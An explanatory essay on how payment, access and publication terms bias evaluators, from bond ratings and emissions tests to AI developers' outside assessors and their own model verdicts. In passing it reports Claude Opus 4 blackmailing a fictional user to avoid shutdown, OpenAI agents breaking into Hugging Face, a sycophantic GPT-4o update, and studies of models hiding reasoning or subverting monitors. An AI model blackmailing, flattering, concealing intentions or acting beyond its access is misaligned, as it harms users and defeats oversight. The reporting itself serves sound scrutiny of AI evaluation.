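Bond rating is a rare case in which the payer changed while the tester stayed the same. Standard & Poor's (S&P), which rates how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had switched four years earlier.

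*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched to charging bond issuers, but the difference disappeared afterwards. S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. They rose only for bonds with more potential for conflicts of interest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

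Comparing S&P's ratings with Moody's is a good way to rule out changes that affected all bonds, but it does not show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P may previously have been too harsh.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends having issuers pay for their own ratings. The think tank points out that higher ratings went with lower default rates over ten years, even for the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. But this shows only that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order. The order would have been the same if they had rated everything one category too high. In pass or fail testing, a small upward shift like that matters because it can turn a borderline fail into a pass.

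Charging investors doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those bonds but face capital rules that make low-rated ones costly to hold, so they benefit from generous ratings. The same could happen with any payer who gains from a particular verdict.

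Vehicle testing shows that testers can lose business by failing clients who are free to go elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 licensed stations in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price. Most stations also did repairs, which gave them a reason to keep customers happy. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year.

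Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by roughly 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, that amounts to passing about one more car in every 100 that should have failed. Competition seems to have slightly worsened a problem that was already large. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York that estimated stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

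Bennett and colleagues did not retest the cars, so they had to infer leniency from the pattern of pass rates. The pattern fits well:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, whose test was easier to manipulate, and nearly absent in newer ones.
- Stations in their first year, which had few regular customers, reacted more strongly to competition than established ones.

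If developers chose among evaluators, having more of them could make a lenient one easier to find, so it would not necessarily make AI safety verdicts more reliable.

### Auditors who believe their own verdicts

All of this could be deliberate. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether a client's interests also affect what evaluators privately believe.

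Researchers gave five ambiguous accounting cases to 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The first group also valued the companies more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant. The scenario was hypothetical, with no real client and no money at stake.

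A second experiment, with 112 members of the public, separated public statements from private beliefs. Some participants acted as advisers to the buyer or seller of a fictional company. After advising their client, they gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. They earned a bonus if it was close to the value a panel of experts had settled on, $14 million.

Sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Advisers on a fixed fee, who gained nothing by favouring their client, were biased too, and the payment scheme made no significant difference to private estimates. Advisers also underestimated their own bias. Those working for buyers thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

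A third experiment varied how well advisers knew their clients. Closer contact did not significantly increase the bias, although the groups were small. Advisers who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased than the rest, but not significantly.

Unconscious bias weakens the deterrent in the model, because an evaluator who sincerely believes a false verdict does not expect to be caught. Back-checks can still reveal the error afterwards. In Gujarat, deliberate misreporting was probably a larger problem than unconscious bias, because the price of an audit often didn't cover the measurements. AI evaluators who do all the work and then have to interpret an ambiguous result may be more like the accountants.

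### Reputation and penalties

Concern for reputation can counter the pressure to pass clients, because a pass means little if the tester passes everyone. Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's usual system, but this clearly wasn't enough to keep reporting honest there. They also argue that auditors have better incentives in a market with only a few firms, but that recent US history suggests this is not enough without regulatory oversight.

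Rating agencies may be more careful when their strongest clients can borrow without relying on ratings. Ahmed (2014), in *Competition in lending and credit ratings*, models a single agency that charges issuers. If its ratings fail to distinguish strong companies from weak ones, the strong companies can borrow from banks instead, and the agency loses their fees. Ahmed tested this on two events that made bank lending more available relative to the bond market, including a 1994 law that reduced barriers to lending across US state lines. Ratings became more informative for the affected companies. This is compatible with the findings from New York, because a rival testing station offers an easier pass, whereas a bank lets strong companies avoid relying on ratings.

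Evidence on penalties is mixed. In 2010, New York conducted nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of testing stations, at least one per station. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Stations facing more competition were still more lenient in that period, so the penalties did not remove the incentive to be lenient, though leniency might have been worse without them.

The accountants in the first experiment by Moore and colleagues may have been unusually cautious. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried that its fate would reflect badly on them. They rejected the proposed accounts nearly three quarters of the time. But the researchers had deliberately chosen questionable accounts, and the consent form mentioned bias, so it is hard to say how much the scandal contributed to the rejections.

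### How far the comparison applies to AI

None of these studies involved AI evaluators, whose market is different. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms served hundreds of plants, but few companies build the most capable AI models, so an evaluator that loses one client may lose much of its work. Access may also matter more than money. METR took no payment for its work on Claude Opus 5.5, but it still needed Anthropic's cooperation to test the model.

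The bigger difference is that a pollution reading has an agreed unit, a standard method and a legal limit. A second team can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, and if the auditor's figures are lower at plant after plant, chance can't credibly explain the gap. An AI verdict often has no agreed true value to compare it with. A second evaluator who reached the opposite verdict might just have made a different choice, such as how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. In the model, this lowers the chance of being caught, however many back-checks there are, because an evaluator can defend a biased verdict as a matter of judgement.

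Some parts of an AI evaluation are easier to repeat than a pollution reading. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, but a developer can preserve one version of a model and let another team run it on the same tasks with the same harness. If the results differed by more than chance would explain, the first team would have to explain why. Such a back-check would catch invented scores and many honest mistakes. It would not show whether the tasks represented the real danger or whether the elicitation was strong enough, and an evaluator under pressure has the most room to be lenient on those two questions.

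## How AI developers can influence outside evaluators

An AI developer can influence an outside evaluator without asking for a false statement. It can choose the evaluator and set the fee. It usually has a say in the scope and timetable, controls access to models and staff, may review the text before publication, and decides whether to invite the evaluator back. These powers all have legitimate uses, so a developer that holds them has not necessarily distorted a verdict. Nobody appears to have run an experiment like the one in Gujarat on AI evaluators, and the evidence consists mostly of published terms and a few disputes.

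### Selection and payment

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts consider a risk to independence, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. A developer could pick an evaluator known for leniency. It could also pick a rigorous one that lacks expertise in the most worrying question, and get a sound report that doesn't address it.

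Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise in frontier models, should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria exclude some obvious conflicts of interest, but Anthropic still judges who meets them.

Developers can also have a say in which individuals evaluate them. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is sending staff to work inside OpenAI, and OpenAI must approve each of them. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds for refusing someone, but a company could also use them to keep out a persistent critic.

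Some of the best-known AI evaluators refuse payment, so it is less of a problem than in industries where clients pay for their own audits. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the organisation accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other companies have given it access and tokens. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

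Free tokens can still affect a verdict, because a test with a small token budget can miss what a model is able to do. An evaluator that relies on donated tokens can run a larger test only if the developer donates enough.

The owners of any evaluation firm that a developer might buy also have a financial reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even if it never pays for an evaluation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its new assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which suggests that its owners value their independence.

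### Scope and time

A narrow scope rarely makes a report false, but it leaves some routes to harm unexamined, so an unsafe model can pass even when the report is accurate. In October 2026, METR published a proposal for assessing whether a developer's models are aligned. When OpenAI agreed to an assessment the following month, it acknowledged in a footnote, quoted by the magazine Mother Jones, that the scope would be "less expansive than what METR outlines".

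Evaluators also narrow their own scope. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 2025 coding model from OpenAI, METR left out alignment, misuse and several other risks, and described at least one omission as its own decision. OpenAI has written that it scopes work by outside labs as open-ended testing in which teams use their own methods. This lets evaluators choose their methods, but not necessarily the questions they test.

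Evaluators with less time can test a model less thoroughly. METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025 than it had for earlier models such as o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more elicitation would have produced higher benchmark scores. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. Both could be right, since a rushed test can miss abilities in a model that is still safe to release.

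Giving a red team less time can greatly weaken the evidence from its tests. Suppose the team needs one day for each independent attack on a model's safeguards, and every attack fails. The 95% upper bound on the attacks' success rate is about 26% after 10 days and about 45% after five. In both cases the team can truthfully report that no attack succeeded, and a reader who doesn't know how long the team had will give the two reports equal weight.

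METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) as a periodic review of companies instead of single models, with no link to public releases. A developer has less reason to hurry such a review, but METR still relied on the participants to share models and information.

### Access to models, records and staff

When METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol, its confidence in OpenAI's oversight rested partly on incidents that OpenAI had shared. Sharing them counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company trying to hide misbehaviour would have had reason to withhold them. But an evaluator can't tell from the incidents it receives how many others the company withheld. Suppose a developer knows of ten incidents, two of them serious, and shares only the eight minor ones. The evaluator would think the developer reports its problems openly and become more confident in its oversight,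 although knowing about all ten should have made it less confident.

METR was also reassured that OpenAI had not trained against the model's written reasoning, because doing so might have taught the model to conceal its intentions. An outsider can check such a claim only with access to training records.

Employees can tell an evaluator which records to ask for. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If the developer chooses which employees an evaluator may interview, it can keep the evaluator away from the people most likely to disagree with the official account. The developer may also choose employees because they know the most about the subject, and the evaluator will find it hard to tell which reason explains the choice.

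### Publication and future access

A developer has the most control over outside findings when it publishes them in its own system card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveyed AI companies about safety, that it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". This wording lets OpenAI decide what is relevant. Evaluators that publish separately have more freedom, but often still face limits. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

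A developer that reviews a report before publication can remove evidence, soften the wording or delay a finding until after a release. Its review can also correct mistakes. METR approved the final text and so could refuse edits it found unacceptable, but readers of the summary can't see what changed between drafts.

The hope of future access may be the hardest pressure to detect, because nobody has to mention it. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, more access and wider publication rights after SecureBio reviews part of Anthropic's August risk report. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but have not finalised the details. In both cases the evaluator will write its report while it still wants something from the company. Neither case shows that a verdict changed, and each company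 could have good reasons to see how a first project goes before agreeing to a larger one.

A non-profit that takes no fees can report a fail without losing income, but it could lose the chance to do its research. If it exists to study the most capable models, it might fear that more than losing a contract.

Developers that publish their models' weights give up most of their influence over outside evaluators, because anyone with enough computing power can test the models without permission. METR lists its evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, while its evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models had no company involvement.

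### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The broadcaster CNA reported the terms on 22 October. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

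METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some of their previous evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

The restriction on disclosing redactions matters more than the redactions. If readers are told that OpenAI removed two passages about monitoring from a summary, they know where to be cautious. Without that information, they can't tell whether the summary lost nothing or lost its main finding. METR and Redwood partly addressed this problem by publishing the restriction.

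The findings were also published more than ten weeks after the work ended. The evaluators had assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the exercise. The delay gave OpenAI time to fix problems before attackers could read about them, but the public learned about a system that had since changed.

### From Altman's pledge to the November agreements

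In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded assessors, outside evaluators whose staff work within the company and use its internal systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same and give assessors "employee-like access". He made the promise after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Ten days later OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessments, summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted assessors to examine whether the evidence in its safety cases held up, whether its teams had followed the conditions in those cases, and whether its training rewarded deception. The document also gave developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions.

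OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
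| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, with a public report on released models only |
| Goodfire | What models' internal workings reveal about problems during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's assessment, the most specific, will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong evaluations do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. If any claim were false, OpenAI would have to rely more on the others.

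To test the claims, Apollo will get training data, records of training changes, flagged behaviour, and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the models' reasoning and the rewards they received. It can also question versions of a model saved partway through training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property.

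METR's work concerns a single training run, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to let METR assess the company's monitoring as well. For that run, METR can sample saved versions of the model, search training and test records, and read the monitoring records. This lets METR look for misbehaviour that OpenAI never noticed, which it could not find by reading only the incidents OpenAI had selected.

Transluce will work with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. It can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. It can also run some of its own tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

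Goodfire's role is different because the company will mostly help OpenAI find and fix problems during training. Mowshowitz writes that this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make models safer, but in the Frontier Model Forum's terms it supplements the developer's work and does not check a safety claim.

### Has OpenAI kept the promise?

OpenAI has not yet provided the access that Altman described. Transluce states that its own access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts an Apollo assessor, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

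OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's statement that assessors receive "access to some of the same internal resources our researchers use". The words "some of" are accurate, because the programme gives assessors less access than was promised.

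Mowshowitz sees the agreements as good news because credible assessors are doing valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow. He also concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's promise of 12 September. He notes that OpenAI did not mention that promise and instead presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. The later Transluce assessment, if it goes ahead with broader access, will show whether OpenAI is working towards the promise or has replaced it with a smaller one.

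### Redaction, attestation and disputes

Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for having the "final say on much of what is being investigated". This criticism is fair with regard to scope, staff and access. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI does not, however, have a general veto over Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

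Suppose Apollo finds that OpenAI's monitors miss a certain kind of sabotage, and the evidence is in confidential code. OpenAI could have the code removed from the report. Apollo could still publish its conclusion and explain that the supporting evidence was removed. Readers would then know about the problem, but they would have to take Apollo's word for it, which is a real drawback.

The rule against redacting evidence for bad motives is hard to enforce in borderline cases. Most evidence about training is confidential, so a company that disliked a finding could usually give an acceptable reason for removing the evidence. Apollo's right to describe the effect of redactions is therefore more useful than the rule, because it doesn't require anyone to prove OpenAI's motives.

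A stricter rule applies to what employees say. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, and a written attestation is stronger evidence than an informal remark. But when an employee describes something that left no record, OpenAI can keep the statement out of the report by declining to attest to it.

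Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which amounts to a veto. If its most serious finding concerned such a model, the public would not learn of it from the report. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the people who oversee the company would at least know.

Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but no outside body can decide a dispute.

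The protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which are normally delays before someone moves between two organisations whose interests conflict. Such rules can protect a developer's secrets as well as an evaluator's independence, since AI companies worry that assessors will take proprietary information to rivals. They do less about conflicts from past collaboration. Apollo and OpenAI have worked together to stress-test training meant to prevent scheming, so Apollo may now assess models trained with methods it helped to examine. That experience makes Apollo a more capable assessor but may also make it more sympathetic.

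### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to what both companies promised. Since October 2026, six METR employees have had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question them without revealing what they cover. METR and Redwood lacked that right in their summer pilot at OpenAI.

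Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic can block it from publishing, while OpenAI has no such power over Apollo. A comparison of the two companies therefore depends on which evaluators it covers.

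The terms changed during the negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. A well-known evaluator evidently has some bargaining power, and probably more than a new or little-known one, because a company that wants people to trust an outside review needs a credible reviewer.

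### The October dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood in their inquiry.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he was being fired over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't explain what he had done or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property.

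Wang, by contrast, says that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that the three dismissed employees had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. After their dismissal, the three published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, and the company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment.

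The public statements don't show who is right. An employer often has reasons not to describe misconduct in detail, and employees can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Whichever account is correct, the dismissals could affect evaluations. Staff who can't tell which conversations with METR are acceptable have a strong reason to say less, so an evaluator who interviews them learns less about what the company's documents leave out.

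Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI didn't end the relationship, since METR was among the four assessors it announced in November.

### Why developers want these controls

Some secrecy is necessary because, as Anthropic points out, information relevant to safety could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive details, such as those about computing and training. Embedded evaluators can get around this problem by studying the details and publishing only their conclusions. Delaying publication is also justified if a report describes a weakness that attackers could use before the company fixes it.

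The same fact can be both a trade secret and a danger sign. If a new training method made a model more capable but taught it to hide its reasoning, the developer would want to conceal the method from rivals, while the public would want to know what the method did to the model. According to a person who spoke to Reuters, overlaps like this lead to disputes and redactions.

Access also depends on trust. A company that expects leaks will share less, and an evaluator that rejects every condition the company sets may end up testing the released product with only a customer's access. Limited access can be much better than none, provided the evaluator reports the limits honestly.

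These arguments support keeping some evidence confidential, but not hiding the fact that a developer has removed something, since an evaluator can usually disclose a redaction without revealing what was removed. METR's agreement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI both allow such disclosure.

### Pressure towards alarming findings

Evaluators can also gain from finding danger, in which case the likely error is a false fail. An alarming result attracts press coverage and may help an organisation raise money or persuade politicians that its work matters.

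In July 2025, AISI criticised many scheming evaluations for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and drawing exaggerated conclusions, as Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's lead AI official, said the methods were "effectively designed to grab headlines". Sacks had a political interest in playing down the risks. AISI's criticism carries more weight because the institute evaluates models itself, but AISI did not measure how far any desire for attention had biased the results.

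The best-known example came from a developer, Anthropic, whose researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and tried repeatedly, closing off the model's milder options. For instance, they told it that the chief executive was on a plane and out of reach. Most press coverage didn't make this clear. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said he had wanted to educate people with a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible".

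Such a demonstration is good evidence that a model can behave badly but poor evidence of how often it will. If a model misbehaves in 1% of scenarios and researchers test 200 independent ones, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one example. Reporting only that example can mislead readers about how common the behavior is, while reporting all 200 results would let them estimate the rate.

An embedded assessor that hopes to be invited back has reason to be lenient toward its host, while a research group that needs attention has reason to be alarmist about whichever model it can test. These pressures don't cancel out, because readers would get too much reassurance about some models and too much alarm about others.

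### Evaluators as public relations

Some critics doubt that the assessments are investigations. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI and the assessors call their work "collaborations", and argues that a truly independent investigator would not accept terms that the company under investigation sets differently for each assessor. A developer can benefit from announcing a respected evaluator months before any findings exist, and few of the people who see the announcement will read the report.

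Publicity can also work against the developer. Three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's new access, METR published a report on how Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models. According to NPR, the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own, and some people responded by calling for new regulation. An evaluator that can publish such findings is of limited use for public relations. OpenAI can more easily use Goodfire's work for that purpose, because the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and outsiders may see only part of what Goodfire finds.

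## Verdicts that developers reach about their own models

Developers reach most verdicts themselves, and outsiders usually get involved later or look at only part of the evidence. Anthropic's own teams tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and wrote a report, which another internal team criticised. The final decision lay with the chief executive and the officer responsible for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's thresholds.

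Developers who evaluate their own models can reach a wrong verdict without lying. A launch date may leave them too little time to test. If a threshold is vague, or the company can change it, they may decide what counts as a pass only after seeing the results. They may also look harder for mistakes in a result they dislike than in one they hoped for.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

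The model did well on most of OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch were concerned about its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while, but none of its pre-launch evaluations measured it.

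OpenAI had to decide whether to trust favourable numbers or hold back the launch because of a vague unease. It launched because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this update. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests measure the same ratings, along with users' preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to get approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, even if it gets that approval through flattery. OpenAI therefore had at least as much reason to doubt the good result as to doubt the testers' comments.

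OpenAI could have taken a few more days to find out what was bothering its testers. Cancelling the launch would have been harder to justify without hindsight, because testers may feel that something is off before many launches that turn out fine. If that happens often, cancelling every time would block many good updates, but OpenAI gives no figure for how often it happens.

OpenAI's rules also made the mistake more likely. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception were used more to track progress. A sycophantic model could therefore pass all the blocking tests. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations. It has also promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good, though the company still makes the final decision.

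### The Opus 4.6 staff survey

With Opus 4.6, by contrast, the scores were worrying but people's impressions were reassuring. Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, which means being able to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. On one task, the model made code run 427 times as fast using an experimental harness. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup represents about 40 hours of expert work.

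Anthropic concluded that its automated tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether better tools and harnesses could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

Anthropic reports in the model's system card that 11 people called this unlikely, three called it likely and two thought it was already possible. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify their views. It reports that each either had an easier or different threshold in mind or was more pessimistic on reflection, and the headline result became 0 out of 16.

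METR found that count was wrong when it examined the survey for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. The correct result was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one who had not answered.

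OpenAI and Anthropic each gave more weight to the evidence that favoured the verdict it wanted. OpenAI trusted the numbers over people's impressions, and Anthropic did the opposite. Each company had a respectable reason for its choice, and two cases don't prove a general pattern.

### Checking only the unwelcome answers

Anthropic had good reason to query answers that seemed inconsistent, but it followed up only with people whose answers implied a fail, so anyone who had answered "unlikely" by mistake had no similar chance to correct it.

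Rechecking only the fails does little harm if the rechecks are accurate. Suppose a test is run on 100 models, half of which should pass, and gets 10% of each group wrong. It produces 45 correct fails, five false fails, 45 correct passes and five false passes. If staff recheck every fail and overturn only the mistaken ones, the number of false passes stays at five. But if they also wrongly overturn one in five of the correct fails, the number of false passes rises to 14, and their share of all passes rises from 10% before rechecking to 22%.

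The main question about the survey is whether the follow-up conversations were neutral. If they were, the one-sided follow-up probably hid very little. Five of the 16 answers were mistaken, an error rate of 31%. If people who believed the model met the threshold had made mistakes equally often, the chance of three of them all answering "unlikely" and escaping notice would be only about 3%.

If the conversations were not neutral, the final count means much less. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a direct conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone strongly, but had seen only summaries of the conversations.

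Even perfect follow-ups would not have fixed the questionnaire, because its most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance of reaching a threshold at 45%, which is too high to rule it out, would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs to the verdict, and its key table covered capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered these problems minor. It was more worried that employees might be bad at judging how AI affects their work, because its own trials of software developers had made it sceptical of such estimates.

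Anthropic also deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles in this survey, whereas its previous surveys had focused on the heaviest users. Heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, but people who rarely use a model are poorly placed to judge what it can do. Staff estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity had a median of 100% and were lower than those in the earlier surveys. The new mix of respondents may account for part of the drop.

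### Thresholds that can move

Anthropic did not decide in advance how many yes answers would count as crossing the threshold. It wrote that it would "broadly expect" many, across most or all of its research areas. Under that description, it could have defended a pass with the original five yes answers out of 16, or treated them as a warning. Fixing the number beforehand, like the scoring rules discussed earlier, would have removed this freedom.

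Anthropic described its suite of AI research tasks as "load-bearing" for the verdict. Opus 4.6 then crossed the thresholds on most of them, and Anthropic said it would stop using the suite because it could no longer rule anything out. Dropping a single test for this reason makes sense, since a high score on a proxy task is only weak evidence of danger. But a developer that responds to each high score by turning to a different kind of evidence will eventually find some that supports a pass, unless it has said beforehand what would count as a fail.

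Anthropic also changed a numerical threshold for biological risk. In a trial that Deloitte designed, experts with PhDs used a model to write a protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus, and graders counted its critical failures out of a possible 18. Fewer failures indicate a more dangerous model. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important signal of increasing capability. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which made the test easier to pass.

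The change in threshold did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. But a later model whose users averaged three would fail under the old threshold and pass under the new one. Anthropic argues that the new figure, 1.8, better represents the bottlenecks people face in turning a complex protocol into laboratory work. That may be right, and because Anthropic published both figures, readers who disagree can apply the stricter one.

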